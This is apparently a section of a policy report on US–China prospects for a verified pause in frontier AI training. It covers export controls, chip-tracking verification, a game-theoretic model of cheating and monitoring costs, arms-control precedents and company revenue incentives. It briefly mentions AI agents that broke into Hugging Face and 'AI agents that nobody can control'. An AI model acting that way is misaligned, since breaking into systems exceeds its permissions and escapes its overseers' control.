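The seven-month gap doesn't show that the two governments are racing towards the same goal. A developer that far behind may be doing all it can with fewer chips, or it may be content to copy methods cheaply after others have paid to discover them. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, note that Chinese models are often cheaper to use than American ones, and that Xi presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a July conference in Shanghai, according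 to Asia Times (2026).

A government that mostly wanted to spread useful AI through its economy and among its partners would lose little from a limit on the largest training runs. But a government that wanted superintelligence and lacked the chips to pursue it directly would also have reason to offer cheap models and build partnerships. We could judge China's aim better from how much computing power its developers devote to frontier training, and whether the state pushes them to do so, than from benchmark scores.

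The gap also makes it harder to agree on what kind of slowdown to adopt. If both countries stopped training on the same day, the United States would keep its lead for as long as the halt lasted. If they agreed on a common ceiling at the present American level, China might reach it in seven months and the lead would disappear. American negotiators would presumably prefer the first arrangement and Chinese negotiators the second, so the two governments could fail to reach an agreement even if both wanted restraint.

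### Slowing only one side

Export controls are the main way the United States tries to slow Chinese AI without slowing its own. It restricts China's access to advanced chips but licenses some sales, such as those of Nvidia's H200. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

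By themselves, these controls do little to slow the global frontier, because American companies are advancing it. They delay when a second country can catch up with those companies. In the Armstrong model, a longer lead would allow the leader to be more careful, which supports part of Amodei's case for controls. But the model assumes that the leader spends its entire lead on safety, and no federal law requires American companies to do that. If they use the extra time to advance further, the controls change who is ahead without making the race much safer.

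Controls also make American calls for a slowdown look like an attempt to keep China behind. Amodei asked for both controls and a slowdown in the same essay. According to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, relaying a Washington Post report, China's minister of state security wrote that some countries use talk of national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology. The complaint is self-interested, but Beijing could reasonably doubt a proposal for mutual restraint from a country that is also tightening restrictions on it.

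Asia Times describes a consensus in China that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. If the companies succeed, the restrictions will have weakened the dependence on foreign suppliers that Fithian and his co-authors want to use to enforce a pause. It is hard to know how much of this would happen without the restrictions, since China has wanted its own chip industry for years.

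The controls could still help in negotiations. Washington could offer to relax them in return for limits it can verify, and restore them if China cheated. But the chips China received in the meantime would make a breakout faster. Inference-only chips would be safer to offer, if designers can make them hard to use for training.

The Trump administration has not decided what its export controls are for. HeadTopics reports that Trump suggested selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. Treasury Secretary Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain exports. China would find it hard to bargain over controls that might tighten or loosen for unrelated reasons.

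### What the two governments have agreed

The 2026 talks began with the threat from criminals and other non-state actors. At the Beijing summit in May, the two delegations discussed safeguards for the most powerful models and planned a protocol to keep such groups from exploiting them. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent considered keeping the US lead of the utmost importance and thought Beijing wanted to talk because of it.

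Trump and Xi went further at the White House on 24 September, establishing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent said later discussions could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

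The incident channel could be valuable in an emergency. If agents like those that broke into Hugging Face got into another country's power grid, its government might mistake the accident for an attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the channel would not delay the next training run, and a country that feels safer with such a channel might even be a little more willing to race.

Bessent gave more detail about the plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two governments to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that they should have "no illusions" about their differences (Lawder and Freifeld, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue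 includes no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. A promise to keep humans involved would limit this advantage if both armies kept it, but having a person approve a machine's recommendation in two seconds might be enough to keep the promise.

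Supporters of a halt can reasonably see the dialogue as the kind of first stage that Scher and colleagues propose. Officials who compare safety tests may later find it easier to discuss limits. So far, however, the two governments have agreed only on measures that don't slow AI development in either country.

### What each government has said about slowing

In September, Trump was reluctant to add AI safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, Lawder and Freifeld report. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI. VOA also quotes him as calling AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people have to watch. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not drift towards global governance, according to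 *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

If Trump means what he says, he thinks the AI race offers a large prize and little danger. With those beliefs, he faces a prisoner's dilemma or, if he also expects to win, prefers an open race. In either case, persuading him that China would keep its word would change little. Evidence of danger might influence him more, as it apparently did when he accepted limits on releases in the summer.

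Beijing speaks more favourably about safety and international rules. In June, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). The ministry's record, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), describes a speech in which Xi called for a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance. In September, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in that system, Anadolu Agency reports.

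The ministry was much less welcoming when a reporter asked about Amodei's September essay. Guo said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Castillo and Chan's Associated Press report does not mention him saying whether China would slow down if the United States did. The essay had called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world, so his answer is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a more neutral proposal.

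In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China does not offer to slow frontier development or name a condition for doing so in any of these statements.

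Xi's words are consistent with both games. A government could give the same speech about human control whether it sincerely feared AI or wanted time to catch up. In each table, a country gains when its rival holds back, even if it plans to race ahead. China is also behind, so it would probably lose less from shared restraints than the United States would.

Trump's refusals are more informative, because in both games an American president would gain by offering to slow down if China verifiably did the same. Trump may doubt that inspections would work, prefer an open race or be holding out for a better bargain, but he has given Beijing little reason to expect that an offer would succeed. Xi therefore has little chance of securing a joint slowdown while Trump holds this position, even if China wants one.

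It is much harder to estimate whether a US president who sought a joint slowdown could get one. That depends mainly on how China would respond to a serious offer, and there is no public record of one, so both the claim that China would never agree and the claim that it would are guesses.

### What would settle the question

The most useful test would be a specific, conditional offer. Washington could propose that both countries apply the same waiting period, or the same limit on training compute, with inspections on both sides. In either game, a government that trusted the inspections to catch cheating in time would accept or bargain over the terms. If a government that trusted the inspections still rejected any such limit, it would probably prefer an open race, and better inspections would not change its mind. A refusal to admit inspectors would be harder to interpret, because it could come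 from a fear of espionage rather than a wish to race.

Through the dialogue, the two governments could also learn whether they see the same danger. Each country's experts could run the same tests for deception and loss of control on their own models, then compare results without sharing the weights. If both sides found the results alarming and still refused any verified limit, the pessimists would have much better evidence than they have now. If the results were reassuring, neither government would have much reason to slow down, and rivalry would not be the main obstacle.

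Sacrifices would be more convincing than speeches. If China delayed its own companies' largest training runs while American companies carried on, that would be strong evidence that it feared AI more than losing the race. An American offer to exchange some of its advantage in chips for verified limits would give Beijing similar evidence about the United States. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

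## Would a joint pause hold? Checking, cheating and time

A joint pause would last only while the United States and China each expected to catch the other cheating in time to respond. A government that expected to detect cheating too late would have good reason to cheat first, or never to join. How long a pause could hold therefore depends on what inspectors can see and how far a cheating country could get before being caught.

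### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors would have to confirm that declared chips do only what their owners claim, and that neither country is hiding enough undeclared chips to matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, proposes tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Few factories make AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the time they are made.

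The simplest method is to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove any unnoticed. Governments could start at once if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in. Less intrusively, each chip could report its location. Servers in known places would send it a signal and time the reply, which shows the farthest away the chip could be. But the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can make the chip seem to be somewhere else. Most existing chips would also need an extra processor for this, and inspectors would first have to find those chips.

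Satellites can help monitor large sites. Epoch AI's *Data centers* combines satellite images with permits to estimate the power and computing capacity of the world's largest AI facilities. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI corrected its estimate for Huawei's Horinger site from the equivalent of 89,000 H100 chips to 81,000, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Outsiders can evidently find a big Chinese data centre and roughly measure its capacity without the Chinese government's help, though they may be wrong by thousands of chips. A few thousand chips in an ordinary warehouse would be much harder to spot, and satellites cannot show what any chip is computing.

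To rule out a forbidden training run, inspectors would have to account for how the chips were used. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides about 7.2 million chip-hours a month. A run at the upper limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁴ FLOP, takes about 280,000 chip-hours at full speed. To be sure no such run took place, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of the month's chip-hours, or about 99.7 percent of the year's if the cheating country spread the run over a year. A limit near the present frontier would be far easier to check, because by Fithian's estimate the same data centre would need more than three years to train GPT-6 Astra.

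Data centres could keep a register of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to see whether the results match. The reruns require a facility that both governments trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. Measuring power consumption is less invasive, but a well-funded state could probably disguise training as something else.

They are more hopeful about slowing the connections between chips. During training, chips exchange enormous updates to the model's weights, whereas a chip that answers questions sends out only text. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but external links too slow for training. However, as distributed training methods improve, separate sites need less communication, so slow links become less effective at preventing training. Several sites with 5,000 chips each might also work together, so a rule that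 exempted small sites would leave a large loophole.

Another device, a secure processor attached to each chip, could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared job. It would sit inside a casing that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, although most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* still put the monitoring technology for a US–China agreement one to two years away. The two forecasts cover somewhat different equipment, but the expected wait doesn't seem to have shortened much.

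Checks on research would depend mostly on interviews and whistleblowers, as in the MIRI draft. Scher and Thiergart think these are likely to be effective. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic argued that controls on data centres would fail if researchers published a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted penalties for sharing such discoveries, with Chinese officials present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know the method, and each could use it in secret. Secrecy would therefore keep a new method from other hidden projects, but not from the two governments best able to hide one.

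Inspection also exposes secrets. Someone who can confirm what a chip is computing may learn how to build a competing model, and a complete list of data centres would help anyone planning to attack them. Some of the devices above would report only whether a job is allowed, but they would have to withstand tampering by a state. Until such devices exist, improving the checks mostly requires giving foreign inspectors more access.

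### Why the time to respond gets shorter

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader:

follower's speed = *a* + *δ* × *G*

Here *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops, the follower draws level after *T* months:

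*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) ÷ *δ*

Suppose diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress at first. Halfway to the leader, diffusion has fallen by half and the follower moves at 60 percent of its original speed. Just before it catches up, it has only its own research and moves at 20 percent of its original speed. It therefore takes about 12 months to close a six-month lead. In the main scenario, diffusion's initial share is 81 percent. Gan took the 12 months as an input from the AI Futures Project and used it to calculate the amount of diffusion.

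In a joint pause, both countries stop advancing but continue to install chips. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months but research capacity doubles only every year, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. A secret project that starts two years into the pause has the same gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but four times the research capacity. This cuts the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 5.74.

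If the leader can restart as soon as it discovers the cheating, it has as long to respond as the cheater needs to catch up. The leader could therefore keep the same visible lead throughout the pause and still lose more than half of its time to respond.

### What it costs to deter cheating

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time. If it is caught, the other country restarts and both get 1. The threat to restart is credible because waiting while a rival advances is worth only 0.6.

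If *p* is the probability of discovery within the window, cheating is worth

3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*

This equals 2.5 when *p* is about 0.32, so inspectors would need only a 32 percent chance of success. Two independent checks, each with a 20 percent chance, would be enough. Real checks may not be independent, because a state that plans to cheat will try to evade all of them.

When the window is shorter, inspectors have to work harder to reach the same probability. Gan measures this effort as *m*, the average number of discoveries a month that monitoring would produce if a country were cheating. Over a window of *w* months, the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), so deterrence requires *m* to be at least 0.383 ÷ *w*. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. Both conditions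 hold only if

*w* ≥ 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Until then, both countries can do at least as well by joining a joint pause and complying with it as by racing. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

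These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The direction of the result is more reliable than the date, which changes a lot with the inputs.

| Change to the scenario | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
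|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The two are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so worth more to both countries. Cheaper monitoring helps even more. The model stops applying at month 31.8, but cooperation doesn't break down then. The proposed pause lasts 36 months, so by that point the leader will restart before a secret project could catch up.

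The main scenario may be too optimistic about what governments would accept. With a 32 percent chance of discovery, a country that cheated would succeed 68 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a breakout within 12 months, a government would need *m* to be about 0.19, more than three times what either country will pay for. The model also leaves out the value of secrets lost to inspectors. If this loss raised the cost of monitoring by about three quarters, cooperation could not be supported even at the start.

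The model may overstate what a country gains by cheating. In the model, a leader that is overtaken during the pause loses its strategic position. In the same scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts at month 36 and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. If a temporary lead is of little use, the follower gains much less by cheating than the model's payoffs imply.

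Greater fear of catastrophe doesn't always make the pause last longer, either. The payoffs are based on a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. When Gan instead uses the physical model's risk, which is 80 percent for a race from the start of the pause, a country that discovers cheating would at first rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Cooperation can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less dangerous.

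### Plan A and its five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan is based on its authors' view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both countries can audit. Existing companies would keep training models below a capability ceiling, which the two governments would raise together. During the pause, the expert-level models already trained would work on making more capable AI safe.

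Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten. The plan's supplement, quoted by a commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The post says that many of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

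With the inputs in the main scenario, a five-year pause would lose support less than a third of the way through. Gan doesn't calculate how long cheaper monitoring could sustain it, but extending the equations gives about 36 months if monitoring costs half as much. Adding matched safety research raises that to about 42 months, still well short of the full 60.

The model doesn't apply straightforwardly to Plan A, though. By 2035 the two countries would have raised their ceiling together for several years, so they would be closer to equals than to a leader and a follower, which makes the result worse. Between equals, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is decisive, and cooperation is never supportable if a six-month lead is decisive.

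The response window shrinks because a secret project gains compute each year, and Plan A's control of new chips would limit that growth. If inspectors controlled every new chip, a hidden project would have only the chips its government had concealed at the start, and the catch-up time would hardly change. A long pause could then survive secret cheating, provided better algorithms did not make the hidden chips much more powerful.

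A country could still cheat openly by expelling the inspectors and using its audited data centres. Tom Davidson calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder", according to *Additional research for Plan A*. If compute doubled every six months for five years, it would grow about 1,000-fold. By Gan's formula, progress that takes 18 months at the start of the pause would then take about one month. Plan A is meant to discourage such cheating by placing each side's newest computers where the other could reach them, but a government might well refuse to expose its most valuable equipment.

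The AI Futures Project wants progress to come from more chips because algorithms, unlike chips, can leak to a hidden project. A commenter on *AI 2040* would rather restrict chips heavily and let algorithms improve, which he thinks would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. This would leave fewer chips for a country to race ahead with if it quit the pause, but it would help hidden projects more. It is probably the better choice if the main danger is open withdrawal. Recent arms control agreements suggest that this danger is serious. The United States announced its withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Russia publicly suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023.

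### How to end a pause on purpose

If governments knew how a pause would end, they might have less reason to leave early. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the exit terms of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of these treaties includes a test for whether it has achieved its purpose and can end. Most explain only how a dissatisfied member can leave.

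Finke wants the conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute to track the real risk, but they also have to be clear enough for rivals to agree that developers have met them. These aims conflict. A five-year limit would be easy to verify, but it would end whether or not AI had become safer, and developers could spend the last year preparing to race. A period without serious AI accidents is also fairly easy to check, but opponents of further development could stage an accident, and a good record with existing models would be weak evidence about the safety of more capable ones.

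Progress in safety research would be a more accurate condition for relaxing a treaty's limits if anyone could define it. Finke describes a private test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the system's developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the private test would have relaxed its limits too soon.

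Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose the conditions. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions in time, they could end the limits or extend them by two years. Leaving the conditions for later is sensible, since researchers may understand the risks better by then. But an extension would need agreement, so a government that wanted to race could refuse and let the limits lapse.

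Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time a company has taken to build a frontier data centre. Finke includes this clause because a country outside the agreement might start to catch up, and would leave it out if no such country existed. The notice period would protect the remaining members only if they could restart their own research within four months.

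Plan A has a similar gap. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see all compute use, but includes no procedure for making decisions. Raising a shared ceiling would require many decisions, and the two governments could fall out over any of them.

### Three agreements and what others could check

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, without a treaty or inspectors, while they negotiated a ban. Other countries could detect large explosions in the atmosphere from fallout and pressure waves, but they might mistake a small underground test for an earthquake. The moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 with about two days' warning. It carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion in history,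 and had evidently prepared for them in secret.

The United States detected the Soviet Union's return to testing immediately and resumed underground tests within two weeks, but it did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union. In Gan's main scenario, an eight-month delay in restarting would make cooperation unsustainable from the first day. A country that agreed to pause AI research would therefore need to keep teams and plans ready to restart, though its rival might see this as preparing to cheat.

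In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' tests from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. A comparable AI agreement would forbid only the largest training runs and allow research on algorithms.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans work that small laboratories can hide, and it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined but ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists could not establish the truth until the 1990s. Finke notes that none of the convention's 189 members has ever used its withdrawal clause. A government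 that wanted such weapons had little reason to withdraw, because it could cheat with little risk of exposure. A ban on AI research would face much the same difficulty, since the same people and equipment can also be used for legal work.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A few companies made most of them, member countries report their production, and scientists can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The system worked, but the rise went undetected for about six years. That delay did limited damage because the ozone layer changes slowly, but it would be far too long if a secret AI project could catch up in six months.

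Chips resemble these chemicals in that few companies make them, which helps. But manufacturers could replace CFCs with other substances at moderate cost, and there is no substitute for a more capable AI model. Judging by the three agreements, verifying a pause on very large training runs looks fairly plausible. Verifying a ban on research looks much less plausible, which is a serious problem for any pause long enough to need one.

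### What would settle the dispute

Governments could test the checks by rehearsing them. The United States could ask one team to hide 5,000 chips, or a forbidden training run inside a permitted data centre, and inspectors to find what was hidden. The exercise could start with American companies and later be repeated with China. A pause of a year or two would look much more realistic if inspectors usually succeeded within two or three months at moderate cost. If hidden runs regularly went undetected for a year, more political will would not be enough to make a long pause hold.

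A second exercise could measure how quickly a paused laboratory can restart. Researchers could also study how much Chinese progress depends on American discoveries, for example by comparing fields where American companies publish their methods with fields where they keep them secret. In Gan's model, a follower that keeps pace entirely through its own research closes a six-month lead in six months instead of 12, which is too fast to sustain cooperation at the assumed monitoring cost.

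A six-month joint pause would give the two governments' inspectors their first real figures on how long detection takes and what it costs, though no exercise can establish how decisive a temporary lead would be. The pause would also risk little for a country with a clear lead. In the main scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would need 12 months to catch up. The leader would restart well before then even if inspectors found nothing, so the follower could narrow the gap but not take the lead.

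## How strong are the economic incentives against slowing down?

Even if inspectors could verify a pause, companies would lose income by observing it. The incentives against a long halt are very strong because investors have already paid for years of future growth. The incentives against a delay of a few weeks are much weaker, especially if competitors delay too.

### The money already committed

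The best public revenue figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts its revenue for the whole of 2025 at $4.59 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI is not listed, so estimates of its revenue depend on what it tells investors. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters source who put it at $50 billion a year in October, with $70 billion projected by the end of 2026.

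| Measure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company filing, unaudited |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, October 2026 | $50 billion | One unnamed source, unaudited |
| Anthropic's spending commitments | $895.4 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's share sale, with private placements | Over $107 billion | Company figures |

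Nearly all of the $895.4 billion is for computing capacity and infrastructure. Anthropic will pay it over time under purchase and lease agreements, but it equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company's compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, which implies a total of about $19 billion. Larger companies such as Google and Microsoft were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

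Anthropic's share offering on 19 November was the largest in history. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion worth privately. By the end of the month, Anthropic's market value was nearly $1.42 trillion, about 40 times its revenue over the 12 months to September, based on figures in the German stock report *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). That valuation makes sense only if investors expect sales to keep growing for years.

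### Who would lose from a slowdown

Shareholders would lose the most from a long halt. Anthropic's seven founders owned about 10 percent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and many employees own shares too. But Anthropic's outside shareholders have less power to demand speed than those at most companies. Its directors must weigh its public-benefit purpose alongside shareholders' interests (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi also expects the founders to stay in control indefinitely.

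Chip makers both supply AI companies and invest in them. The private buyers of Anthropic's shares were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Most of them make chips or chip components, and a halt to frontier training would cut demand for these products. Chip makers would probably lose less from the hardwired pause described earlier, because it would require replacing old inference chips with new ones.

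Customers would keep the models they already use but wait longer for better ones. The wait would affect many businesses, since more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over a year. Many might hardly notice a six-week delay, though. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40 percent reported cost savings from AI of less than 10 percent.

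Governments count on AI for growth and strategic advantage. Treasury Secretary Bessent said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Governments also have to worry about the stock market. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell more than 11 percent between early October and Anthropic's debut, partly because investors feared an AI bubble. A president who ordered a long halt at such a time would risk a much larger fall and probably get the blame for it.

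### Slowing alone and slowing together

A company that slows down alone delays the revenue from its next model and loses customers to competitors. If all companies slow down by the same amount, each one only delays its revenue.

Suppose two companies each sell $1 billion of AI services a week. The leader is about to release a new model, and its rival will release an equally good one 13 weeks later. During those weeks, the leader sells $1.5 billion a week and the rival sells $0.6 billion. Once both have new models, each sells $1.1 billion a week. These figures are invented, but the weekly sales are roughly the size of Anthropic's.

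Now suppose the release slips by six weeks.

| | Leader's sales over a year | Rival's sales over a year | Length of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody delays | $62.4 billion | $50.7 billion | 13 weeks |
| Only the leader delays | $59.4 billion | $53.1 billion | 7 weeks |
| Both delay | $61.8 billion | $50.1 billion | 13 weeks |

The leader loses $3 billion by delaying alone but only $0.6 billion if both delay. The difference is the $2.4 billion that the rival gains when the leader delays alone. The rival is $3 billion better off carrying on than joining the delay, so an agreement between the two would be hard to keep unless someone enforced it.

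The leader could lose more if some customers never came back. If its sales were 5 percent lower once both companies had the new model, delaying alone would cost it another $2.1 billion by the end of the year. If the leader alone delayed every new model by an extra six weeks, its lead would shrink from 13 weeks to seven after the first delay and one after the second, and the third would leave it five weeks behind.

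Idle equipment is a minor cost by comparison. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100 chips cost about $3.1 billion. If they last four years, leaving them idle for six weeks wastes around $90 million, less than a tenth of one week's sales. Newer chips cost more, but a company that is short of computing power could use the chips from a postponed training run to serve paying customers and recover some of what the delay cost. OpenAI, for example, stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because it lacked capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

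Companies behave as if slowing down alone would cost them much more than slowing down together. Altman talked to his staff in September about coordinating a pause with rivals. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone.

A law that applied only to American companies would remove most, but not all, of what a company loses by slowing down alone, because customers could still switch to Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up only about a fifth of a seven-month American lead. Astral Codex Ten argues that the costs of safety are too small to decide the race with China, because the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China in late 2025. This argument is convincing for a single six-week delay, but much less so for a halt of several years.

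### What restraint has cost so far

OpenAI said it "incurred great cost" when it tightened security after the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the changes also delayed OpenAI's frontier research. OpenAI's most precise figure was for monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference being monitored. OpenAI does not plan to charge customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

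These are mainly the costs of safer operations, and they would remain if every company adopted the same standards. We can't tell from them how many customers OpenAI lost because others kept going. Competitors kept going in August, when Anthropic told Axios that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. OpenAI also benefits from appearing to make a sacrifice, so its general statements about cost are weak evidence.

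OpenAI paused training again in September and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Its sales apparently held up, and in October it reportedly told investors that growth had sped up since the launch of GPT-6 Astra. But Astra was already on sale, and any harm from the pause would appear only when later models arrived late.

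Anthropic's experience is better evidence about the effects of losing a lead. It held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later estimated that this gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts. Yet its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue might have risen faster with Mythos on general sale, but holding the model back did not stop the company from growing.

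Anthropic's growth slowed to 47 percent in the third quarter. thezvi thinks that customers disliked several of its models and that Astra impressed them. If he is right, customers do switch when a competitor has a better model, which supports the main assumption in the example above. Still, 47 percent in three months is extraordinary growth. Demand for AI was rising so quickly that a company could lose ground to its competitors and still sell much more than before.

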